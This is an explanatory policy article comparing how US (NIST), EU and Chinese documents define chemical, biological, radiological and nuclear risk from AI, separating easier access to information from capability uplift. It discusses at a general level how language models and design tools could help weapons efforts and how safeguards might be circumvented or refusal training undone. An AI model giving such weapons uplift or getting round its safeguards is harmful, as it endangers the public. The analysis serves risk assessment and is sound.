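# Information access and capability uplift: how NIST, the EU and China define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from AI

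## Weapons information, weapons capability and the three documents

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. The abbreviation also refers to the materials used in these weapons and the risks that come from them. Since 2024, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and China have each published a document asking AI developers (the organisations that train AI models and make them available) to guard against helping anyone build or use CBRN weapons.

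The three documents do not all address the same danger. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could be dangerous because of what it tells someone or because it enables them to do something they could not do before. The two often occur together, but not always. If a model summarises a published paper about a pathogen for a reader who could have found the paper in a minute, it provides weapons-relevant information without making the reader more dangerous. If a model works out why a routine laboratory procedure keeps failing, its answer may contain nothing secret, yet a weapons project might have ended without it.

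Information access is how easily a person can obtain, understand or combine knowledge relevant to a weapon. Capability uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or in the harm they achieve, when they add an AI model to what they already have. Uplift is therefore measured against a baseline, which is the resources the person has without the model, such as a search engine, a library, a degree or a helpful colleague. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes in a footnote that any notion of harm presumes a baseline scenario that the harmful factor makes worse. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline chosen. The same chatbot may add a good deal to what a layperson can do with a search engine and almost nothing to what a working microbiologist can already do.

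### What CBRN covers

The obstacles an attacker faces vary greatly across the four kinds of weapon, and so does how much difference a model could make.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of weapons limited by access to materials. Textbooks have explained the physical principles for decades, but fissile material comes from large, expensive installations that states own or supervise, and a chatbot's explanation cannot replace it. A radiological weapon is much simpler, since it only scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The idea is easy to explain, but it is hard to obtain a radioactive source and survive handling it.

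Knowledge of chemistry is widespread, but governments control the trade in many of the starting materials for chemical weapons, and making enough to hurt a large number of people takes equipment and experience. Biological weapons use living organisms or the toxins they produce. Because organisms multiply, the quantity of material matters less and knowledge and skill matter more, so an AI model could contribute more. Organisms may also spread from person to person, which is why the biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, thought the risks from biological agents might exceed those from chemical ones. His paper deals only with biology, and its conclusions would need considerable adjustment to apply to nuclear weapons.

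### From planning to use

A weapons effort runs, in general terms, through planning, acquisition, production and use.

Planning depends mostly on information, and it is where a language model has the most obvious role. Sandbrink wrote that such a model, unlike a search engine, can combine knowledge from many sources, put it in terms a non-expert can follow, and raise considerations the user did not know to ask about. He left open whether the models of 2023 were better than the internet for learning. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology, but one hypothesis is that the cult failed because he misunderstood a basic point about the agent he was using. ChatGPT readily explained the point when Sandbrink tested it in June 2023. He added that the cult had other reasons for failing,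 so a chatbot would not necessarily have given it a weapon.

Information still helps in the acquisition stage, but only up to a point. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used language models to gather information about dangerous agents and gaps in suppliers' checks. The exercise had no comparison group searching the internet for the same information, so it shows what the students could find but not how much the models helped. An attacker who knows what to order also has to get someone to supply it, and can still fail if suppliers check orders properly. This is why Sandbrink put so much weight on compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he placed "at the boundary from the digital to the physical".

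Production is where written instructions most often turn out to be insufficient. Aum's lead scientist had the relevant protocols for another of the cult's projects and could not make them work. What he seems to have lacked is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sandbrink distinguished several kinds of it, which a model would affect to different degrees:

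- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of handling a pipette. A model that only gives instructions leaves it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has documented well but that a person could put into words. A model that tailors its instructions and helps with troubleshooting might supply some of it.
- Communal tacit knowledge arises when people from different specialities work together. A model that draws on many disciplines might partly replace the missing colleagues.

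Weak tacit knowledge makes it hard to separate information strictly from capability. It is information because it can be put into words, but a library search would not find it, and it is useful only for getting a procedure to work. A model might still be good at troubleshooting even if its developer had removed every dangerous document from its training data.

Materials and equipment remain a barrier. In 2024 NIST wrote that making and using chemical or biological agents would continue to require both expertise and supporting materials and infrastructure. Sandbrink had argued in 2023 that the somatic barrier might shrink too if models could direct laboratory robots, because less of the work would depend on human hands. He also described an organisational barrier: the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret, and terrorist groups have probably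 had the same trouble. An AI system that did much of the scientific work itself would let a small group do without a large team. This was a forecast at the time, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, surveys recent advances that include both agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and AI-enabled autonomous laboratories.

Sandbrink reasoned that AI assistants may also lead more groups and individuals to attempt a laboratory feat by making it look achievable, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds. A test of a single user would not detect this effect, because the change is in the number of attempts.

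The history that Sandbrink cites suggests that the obstacles to using biological weapons have had little to do with missing information. The United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never deployed its own, probably because it was unsure that they would work and feared retaliation. Better access to existing knowledge would not have changed either decision, though a more predictable weapon might have.

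### Novices and experts

That last possibility is a different sort of help, and Sandbrink's paper introduced the distinction. He argued that language models mainly lower barriers, meaning they could bring more people up to a level of capability that others have already reached. He gave the name "biological design tools" to specialised AI models that learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that these tools mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that the most capable actors could cause. NIST adopted his term a year later and widened it to cover chemistry.

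He described what would happen without safeguards. With neither kind of AI, most individuals cannot access biological agents, and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models spread existing capabilities to more people, while design tools increase what already capable actors can do. With both, more people gain these increased capabilities, and this combination worried him most.

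This distinction bears on the difference between information and capability. When a model helps a novice catch up, it makes existing knowledge easier to reach, so "access" is a fair word. The word fits the expert badly, because a tool that helps produce a new design adds to the stock of dangerous knowledge. List-based controls have a similar weakness. Export rules and DNA screening cover agents and sequences already known to be dangerous, but Sandbrink expected design tools to make it easier to create harmful things that resemble nothing on the lists.

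A person can be an expert in one step of a project and a novice in the next. Aum's lead scientist was a trained virologist and still made mistakes on matters outside his speciality. Help that lowers barriers may therefore be very useful even to highly qualified people, and a study that recruits only undergraduates, or only professors, will not fully measure its effect.

Sandbrink thought the distinction between the two classes of tool might not last. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. A language model could let users operate a design tool in plain language, help turn a design into a physical agent, or eventually become better at design than the specialised systems. He called the risks he described largely speculative and asked for careful studies of how much uplift AI gives compared with the internet.

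AI-enabled biological tools have spread quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. The count does not measure the harm that any of them makes possible. The review also describes how researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Such knowledge is dual-use because it serves both legitimate science and weapons, and a developer who withholds it from people seeking weapons will usually withhold it from scientists too.

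### The three documents

None of the three documents creates a legal duty by itself, but a developer may face quite different consequences depending on which one it ignores.

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, published its voluntary Generative AI Profile in July 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI had called for it. The profile applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, to models that generate text, images and other content. It is meant for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, including a hospital that buys a chatbot as well as the company that trained it. The profile lists twelve risks, starting with CBRN, which it describes chiefly as easier access to information or design capabilities. It then suggests numbered actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses.

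The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, according to the statement by its chairs and vice-chairs in *AI Act Documents*. CBRN is one of four risks that the chapter requires signatories to always assess, and the drafters were concerned that models could lower the barriers to causing such harm and increase its impact. The chapter covers few developers, since signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that it is relevant only to providers (the EU's word for developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models.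 In July 2025, the working threshold was training that used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the AI Act, whose obligations for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to CSET, signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that EU regulators will treat adherence to the code as showing compliance with the Act. The European Commission (2025) made the slightly weaker claim that providers can rely on the chapter to comply. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

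China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0, with China's national computer emergency response centre, on 15 September 2025. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has separate guidelines for model and algorithm developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public. Version 2.0 instead organises the guidelines by stage in the life of an AI system, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards office in China. Version 2.0 also refers to a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities.

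The framework is not binding, and the regulator's notice on version 2.0 calls it a "technical document", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged the framework's main audience to be Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They had some evidence for this, since TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 within four months of its release, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

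Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) again described the framework's measures as recommendations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and security risks are spreading from cyberspace into the physical world.

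## The NIST profile: easier access to information or design capabilities

NIST defined CBRN risk twice in 2024. It released a draft of the Generative AI Profile on 29 April, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. NIST took public comments until 2 June and published the final text on 26 July. It called the risk "CBRN Information" in the draft, then renamed it "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and gave it a new definition in the final profile.

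### How the definition changed

In April NIST defined the risk as "Lowered barriers to entry or eased access to materially nefarious information" about CBRN weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". In July NIST changed this to "Eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities". The new definition still refers to CBRN weapons, but the other dangerous materials or agents it covers no longer have to be biological.

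"Synthesis" here means combining information, not making a chemical. A model can therefore fall under the final definition even when every fact it gives is already public, if it saves someone the work of combining them. The draft mentioned this kind of help when discussing the risk but left it out of the definition.

The mention of design capabilities is the larger addition. It explicitly covers tools that produce new designs, a case that "access" describes poorly, but the definition names no other capability. If a model talks someone through a failing experiment or directs a laboratory robot, the definition covers that help only to the extent that it counts as information.

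NIST also removed the phrase "Lowered barriers to entry", which was the part of the draft closest to capability uplift, since an AI system can lower a barrier without giving anyone information. The final profile keeps similar language for hacking, where the risk includes "Lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities". It therefore describes cyber risk by what people become able to do, and CBRN risk by what they can find out, piece together or design. The removal may matter less than it seems to, because the phrase appeared under the heading "CBRN Information" and may have referred only to barriers to information.

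Both versions limit the information to what is "materially nefarious", but neither defines the phrase. A virology paper could be nefarious only because of what a reader intends to do with it and is able to do with it. A developer who wants to apply the definition to a collection of documents therefore has to come up with their own test for which ones qualify.

### The Johns Hopkins comment

In a public comment, biosecurity researchers challenged the draft's choice to define information, calling its wording "both too broad and too narrow". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted the comment, *NIST AI 6001, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, on the last day of the comment period.

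They argued that the wording was too broad because it would cover much information that does not increase real danger, such as general information about a pathogen that is a known weapon but also occurs in nature. "Dangerous biological materials" was also too broad, since it could cover both a reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction and a virus that could start a pandemic.

"Access to information" was too narrow a description because some worrying capabilities involve no transfer of information to a person. The researchers knew of several companies working towards laboratory robots that could make a pathogen from scratch without human direction, or towards related capabilities. They also asked whether a model could tutor a novice through the complexities of practical biology, and they considered such tutoring broader than access to information. They thought NIST had language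 models in mind and had missed other systems, such as models for genetic design and AI agents that run laboratories.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed the name "CBRN Capabilities" for AI capabilities that could enable society-wide harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. Easier access to information would be one of several such capabilities. For a fuller list, the center referred to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, which also covered access to hands-on expertise and raising the limit of what capable actors can do.

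Judging a model by the harm it makes possible would address both complaints, but the proposed definition still has gaps. "Could enable" doesn't specify what the model is being compared with, and a good university library could also enable a lot of harm. The definition might also exclude a chemical attack that killed a dozen people, because the harm would not be on the scale of a whole society. The researchers set a high threshold because organisations have limited resources for assessing risks and should begin with the unacceptable ones. In biology, these included models that make it much easier to bring back extinct viruses able to start a pandemic, or to create new ones.

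They also wanted NIST to treat the four kinds of weapon separately, because measures that would help against a biological design tool have little to do with nuclear risk. Biological design tools were advancing quickly, they wrote, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not keeping pace. They acknowledged the limits of their knowledge and gave no view of the chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Their last main complaint was that the draft's recommended actions on CBRN information dealt with training data and so applied only before training begins. They asked for measures during training, at release and afterwards as well.

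NIST's changes partly matched what the Center had proposed. NIST added "Capabilities" to the name but kept "Information", and the only capabilities it specified in the definition were design capabilities. It kept the four kinds of weapon in one category and set no minimum scale of harm. It also widened the phrase about dangerous materials, which the Center had already found too vague. It is not known whether the comment caused any of these changes. NIST wrote that public comments had informed the profile, and in a footnote it credited "some commenters" with a point about the word "hallucination", but it gave no such credit beside the CBRN definition.

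### What the profile claims about the danger

The definition is a single phrase, but section 2.1 of the profile explains the risk in four paragraphs that cover more than the definition does. NIST began by writing that generative AI may in future help malicious actors obtain CBRN weapons, or knowledge, materials, tools and technologies for designing, developing, producing or using them. This includes physical goods as well as information. The draft's discussion had begun more narrowly, with easier access to information about CBRN hazards.

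NIST then conceded that much of the relevant chemical and biological knowledge is already public. It worried that language models could make this knowledge easier to analyse and combine, especially for people without scientific training. The draft included an example, omitted from the final text, in which testers got OpenAI's GPT-4 to provide general information about unconventional weapons and how they spread. The example was weak evidence of uplift because NIST, like Sandbrink in his student exercise, gave no comparison with an internet search.

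The studies that NIST cited next, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, did make that comparison. According to NIST, they found that language models' answers on biological threats gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". NIST concluded that the best models at the time of the studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. Its draft had said that current models "do not have the capability to plan a biological weapons attack". The more careful final wording describes uplift, meaning what a model adds to a search engine, rather than what a model can do on its own. NIST also limited the finding to models that developers have long since replaced, so it cannot be applied to those of 2026.

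The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had been less reassured by the same research. It pointed out that in OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on all five measures of planning, though the differences were not statistically significant. It added that no study had yet tested language models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature, or models used with biological design tools.

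This evidence is in tension with the profile's own rule for choosing risks. NIST wrote that the profile focuses on risks that already have a base of empirical evidence and leaves aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Yet NIST opens the CBRN section with "In the future", reports studies that found little effect, and ends by placing some of the capabilities beyond existing tools. NIST may have included the risk because of its severity, since it defines risk by both the likelihood of an event and the size of its consequences, but it did not make that argument in the section.

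In section 2.1, NIST wrote that the effect of generative AI on chemical and biological misuse will depend on what the key barriers are for malicious actors (information access may be one) and on how well AI can help actors address them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 of every 100 groups trying to build a weapon already find all the information they need. A perfect source of information could help at most the other five. If only 20 of the 100 find it unaided, the same source could help up to 80 more reach the next stage, where a lack of materials or skill may still stop them. The definition covers both cases because information becomes easier to access in each, but the danger is very different.

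So the definition and the explanation under it use different tests. A developer has a CBRN risk under the definition as soon as a model makes nefarious information easier to get. The condition in the explanation also requires the developer to know where weapons efforts fail, which few AI companies can find out.

NIST discusses chemical and biological design tools in a separate paragraph. In the draft, it described their danger as one of information, because the tools might work out how to create new hazards and this knowledge was unlikely to be public. In the final text, NIST describes the danger in terms of ability instead, saying that these tools "may augment design capabilities" beyond what language models can provide and that it will be important to assess whether they could help people conceive and design new harmful agents. The phrase "design capabilities" in the definition evidently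 comes from this paragraph.

It is less clear how far the rest of the profile applies to these tools. NIST explains in a footnote that "generative AI" in the document generally means generative foundation models, which are large, trained on broad data and used for many purposes. A highly specialised system trained on protein data does not clearly fit that description. NIST did recommend monitoring how well AI tools help with planning CBRN weapons and whether generative systems gain access to relevant data and tools. The second of these would cover a language model that can operate a design tool, however the tool itself is classified.

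### The actions tagged for CBRN risk

NIST follows its list of risks with 212 suggested actions, 31 of which are tagged CBRN. Each action has a code that begins with the abbreviation for one of the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework: Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) and Manage (MG). Thirteen of the 31 belong to Govern, which deals with an organisation's policies and procedures. The ten actions below show most clearly whether the concern is what a model contains and says, or what it might enable.

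| Action | What NIST suggests | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| MP-4.1-005 | Set policies for data collection and retention that consider the disclosure of inappropriate CBRN information | Information |
| MS-2.6-002 | Assess whether training data contains CBRN information, and how much | Information |
| MG-2.2-005 | Analyse the model's output for CBRN-related content | Information |
| MG-3.1-004 | Review training data for CBRN information and, where appropriate, remove it | Information |
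| GV-1.2-002 | Set policies for evaluating risk-relevant capabilities and the strength of safety measures, before release and afterwards | Capability |
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them before approving release | Capability |
| GV-1.3-003 | Write a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models | Capability |
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable | Capability |
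| GV-3.2-005 | Work out in advance what threats a system could pose | Capability |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor released systems for CBRN risks, among others | Capability |

An organisation could carry out the four information actions by searching through text, using a list of topics or a trained classifier and someone to decide which text counts. The capability actions require testing the model and planning what to do if the results are bad. An organisation could complete all four information actions and still release a model that is excellent at laboratory troubleshooting.

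One of the capability actions, GV-1.3-003, is oddly worded, as if the model were the attacker. It recommends evaluating "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". This seems more likely to be loose drafting than a reference to systems that act on their own, because section 2.1 is entirely about malicious people.

The draft profile was firmer than the final version about removing information. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary of four of the draft's actions, one (GV-1.2-005) recommended policies to ensure that training data contained no CBRN information, and another (MP-4.1-009) recommended data policies that involved removing it. The other two called for assessing and reviewing the data. The final profile has no GV-1.2-005, and its action on data policies, now numbered MP-4.1-005, mentions disclosure but not removal.

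MG-3.1-004 is the only tagged action that mentions removing CBRN information from training data, and it leaves organisations plenty of discretion. NIST asks for "reasonable measures" to review the data and for removal "where appropriate", but doesn't explain when that is. It also placed the action under a heading about third-party resources, although a company that trains its own model has at least as much control over the data. A developer building a medical research tool could use the new wording to justify keeping papers on dangerous viruses, which may well be sensible, but a careless developer could use it to justify keeping everything.

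Several other tagged actions would make sense under either reading of the risk. NIST suggests verifying that systems properly handle queries that may lead to weapons creation (MS-2.6-006) and regularly checking whether people can get around the safety measures (MS-2.6-007). It recommends involving national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004), and protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety (GV-2.1-005). It also suggests that organisations reassess the risks when they adapt a model to a new field (MP-4.1-008), for example when they retrain a general chatbot for virology.

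### No baseline and no threshold

NIST refers to "eased access" but does not specify the baseline for comparison. The studies cited in section 2.1 compared against a search engine, but NIST does not recommend that baseline to developers. The profile is more definite about harmful bias, where a footnote explains that its examples compare a person's situation with what it would have been without any AI system. The CBRN definition has no such note, so a developer could choose the internet, its own previous model or a rival's chatbot as the baseline, and might reach a different answer each time.

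None of the 31 tagged actions involves comparing people who have the model with people who do not. NIST does warn in an appendix that testing a model with exams written for humans does not guarantee that it is valid or reliable in the field being tested, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions. A developer would therefore learn little from a high score on a microbiology exam about how much the model helps a novice.

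The profile also sets no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. Under GV-1.3-002, organisations set their own minimum thresholds. Under MG-2.2-001 they compare outputs with their own risk tolerance, and under MG-3.2-009 they use that tolerance to decide when to retire or retrain a pre-trained model. GV-1.3-006 comes closest to a common standard, with examples of unacceptable risk, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "large-scale risks could occur". Read literally, the last example might cover any advanced model, so it helps very little in deciding which models are too dangerous.

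As a result, one developer could hold back a model that helps novices slightly more than a search engine does, another could release a model that helps them far more, and both could claim to have followed the profile. The lack of a threshold is partly deliberate, since one suited to the largest AI companies would be irrelevant to a hospital that buys a chatbot. But the profile gives the companies building the most capable models no firmer guidance than it gives the hospital.

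### AI 800-1 and the executive order's definition

Those companies were the main audience for a second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also numbered NIST AI 800-1. It came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the publications that NIST released on 26 July 2024, the same day as the final profile. The institute's guidelines were also voluntary, but they dealt only with deliberate misuse and concentrated on the organisations that first develop a foundation model.

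The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's first example is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

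This example concerns how hard it is for someone to do four things, and it does not mention information. Two of the four, acquiring and using a weapon, lie well outside what the profile calls design capabilities. "Substantially" implies a threshold, but the order gives no number. "Non-experts" identifies the people for whom these things must become easier. The definition also refers to easy modification, so a developer cannot escape it by training a model to refuse requests if a user could easily undo that training.

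The order's example is narrower than the profile in that it covers only models that lower a barrier for non-experts. It leaves out a tool that helps only trained scientists to design something worse than anything they could have made before. The order introduced its examples with "such as", so a model of that kind might still qualify under the general words about serious risk if it were large and broad enough.

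NIST quotes the same definition in a footnote to the profile but stops at "wide range of contexts", just before the part about serious risk and CBRN weapons. A reader of the profile alone would not learn that the order behind it described the danger in terms of barriers.

### Marginal risk in the two drafts

AI 800-1 also includes the comparison that the profile lacks. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor", including other AI models and digital tools. It recommended that they then set a risk threshold for each threat, considering how far the model cuts the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could carry it out, and how much the model could increase its scale or quality. Like the profile, the draft left the final judgement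 to developers, who chose the threshold and could weigh the model's benefits against the risk.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), made the comparison part of its scope by applying the guidelines to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which the institute called marginal risk. For each threat, developers should assess the new model against the tools that attackers already have, including existing models. They should also consider how many malicious actors there might be and how well existing controls, such as limits on access to physical materials, would stop them. The corresponding practice no longer included setting a threshold for each threat. Instead, developers should match the capabilities they expect with suitable safeguards and justify why those safeguards are adequate.

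The wording leaves open whether existing models count as part of the baseline for marginal risk. If they do, each new release may add little risk over the one before, even when the whole series has added a great deal. A developer who followed the draft would at least have to write down which models it had compared.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that testing a model alone can establish little. Harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may also have other tools that serve them better. The institute turned this condition, which also appears in section 2.1 of the profile, into a procedure. Before training begins, the developer identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help, and what harm could follow.

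### The chemical and biological appendix

Appendix D of the second draft applies this procedure to chemical and biological misuse. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which is part of the separation the Johns Hopkins researchers had asked for in the profile.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguished states, which often have expert teams and specialised facilities, from non-state attackers. The non-state attackers it described included an organised group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A developer can consider each attacker's scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models or get around their safeguards, so the baseline differs for each kind of attacker.

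Next come the barriers that a model could help an attacker overcome:

- Technical barriers include tacit knowledge, gaps between scientific disciplines, and trouble getting laboratory procedures to work. The institute thought that models could reduce these through detailed guidance, including in forms other than text.
- Operational barriers include facilities, equipment, money, staff, and the checks that suppliers make on customers and orders. A model cannot provide a building, but it might identify the minimum that a project needs or suggest other ways to reach the same result.
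- Motivational barriers include never having thought of using such a weapon, believing that it would be too difficult, and fearing that investigators would trace it. A model's help could make a complicated process look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators.

Only some of this help is information in the ordinary sense. Help with the motivational barriers fits the profile's definition especially badly, because encouragement can change a person's mind without giving them new facts. Sandbrink had raised the same possibility when he suggested that AI might increase the number of attempts.

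The U.S. AI Safety Institute proposed three factors for deciding which scenarios deserve detailed study: the severity of the possible harm, the likelihood that models will help actors overcome particular barriers, and the "counterfactual effect", which is the increase in risk beyond what the actor could already do. This effect is smaller for actors who were likely to succeed anyway. Suppose a model raises a specialist's chance of success from 60 to 62 per cent and a novice's from 1 to 6 per cent. The model adds more risk through the novice, even though the specialist remains far more likely to succeed. The novice's gain may still come to nothing if the novice cannot obtain the materials. The institute noted that the impact may be limited when actors overcome technical barriers but not operational ones.

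The institute acknowledged that even the baseline is difficult to estimate because there have been few chemical and biological attacks. It suggested drawing on past incidents and on structured methods for collecting expert opinion, while recording assumptions and disagreements. It also expected government agencies to supply information that companies lack, especially about who might attempt an attack and how.

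For testing, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested starting with methods that need few resources, such as automated sets of hundreds or thousands of questions, and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. In one of the more demanding tests, novices use a model to carry out particularly difficult steps of a dual-use laboratory procedure. If a model fails at a task that experts consider much easier than building a weapon, this is good evidence that it would fail at the weapon too, but a pass shows only that this particular test does not rule out danger. Here too, the institute set aside specialised systems such as protein design models, because testing them typically requires other methods.

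### After the order's revocation

The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had mandated both documents.

Secondary sources don't make clear what happened to AI 800-1. A March 2026 note on BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calls it an active initiative as of August 2025, while Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the consultation as closed. NIST's own page (2025), last updated on 4 February 2025, invites comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. That page is too old to show whether a final version followed, but none of the three sources mentions one, so the marginal-risk approach seems to have remained a draft.

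The profile has kept its official status. In April 2026, NIST's publication page still listed the 2024 version, which NIST's citation record dates to 26 July 2024. The end of the order does not appear to have led to a new definition of CBRN risk.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute that wrote AI 800-1 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The department told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The wording about information therefore remains in American policy in a finished but voluntary profile, while the office that tests models has been told to look at capabilities.

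## The EU code: lower barriers and greater impact

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six days after NIST published its final profile without the phrase "Lowered barriers to entry". By contrast, recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the Act, describes CBRN risk in terms of lower barriers to entry. The Code of Practice, drafted by experts, defines CBRN risk in two parts: lower barriers to entry, as in the recital, and greater impact.

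### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Recitals help people interpret an EU law, but the duties are in its articles. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) reprints Article 55(1), which sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the models against cyberattacks. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, so it can apply before release.

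Article 55(1) does not mention weapons. It covers CBRN risk only as a kind of systemic risk, and Article 3(65) sets three conditions for that:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
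- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

A definition based on information would fit the first condition badly. Much weaker models can also repeat textbook facts about a pathogen, so easier access to those facts is not specific to the most advanced models, but reliable help with a failing experiment might be.

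The same condition also means that the standard changes as models advance. In 2025, the drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as one example of the most advanced models, in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, and newer models have since overtaken it. A developer relying on Article 3(65) alone could argue that help available from last year's models is no longer a systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Signatories of the code cannot use this argument to skip the assessment, because the code always requires them to assess CBRN risk.

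### The CBRN entry, phrase by phrase

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists CBRN first among four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 of its Safety and Security chapter. It defines this category as "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact". Both parts apply to materials as well as weapons, and to every stage from designing, developing and acquiring them to releasing, distributing and using them.

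The entry does not contain the word "information", so it can cover a model that enables an attack without giving anyone information, for instance by running laboratory equipment. The drafters listed the ability to use tools and control physical systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, which covers the laboratory robots that the Johns Hopkins researchers thought NIST had missed. Like NIST's profile, the code is weaker on biological design tools, since it applies only to general-purpose models. But the drafters also counted access to other AI models as a source of risk, so a developer should consider what its chatbot could do with a biological design tool.

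The EU code's "malicious actors" can have any level of skill, whereas Executive Order 14110 referred only to "non-experts". The EU wording therefore covers a trained virologist who is stuck on an engineering problem.

The reference to impact covers what Sandbrink called raising the ceiling. A model that helps a capable group cause more harm than it otherwise could falls under the entry, even if the group had already overcome every barrier. NIST's "design capabilities" cover part of this, but the EU wording also covers help with releasing or distributing a material. The Commission gave impact less prominence when it announced the code. The passage of its press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example and did not mention greater impact.

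The list of activities runs from design to use, so it covers roughly the whole of a weapons effort except the decision to begin one. A model that persuaded someone that an attack was feasible could be covered only under "barriers to entry", and it is unclear whether a lack of confidence counts as a barrier.

### Accidents

A scientist doing legitimate work might accidentally release a pathogen by following a model's confident but mistaken advice about containment. NIST's explanation of CBRN risk is entirely about malicious people, so this case would be hard to find in the profile.

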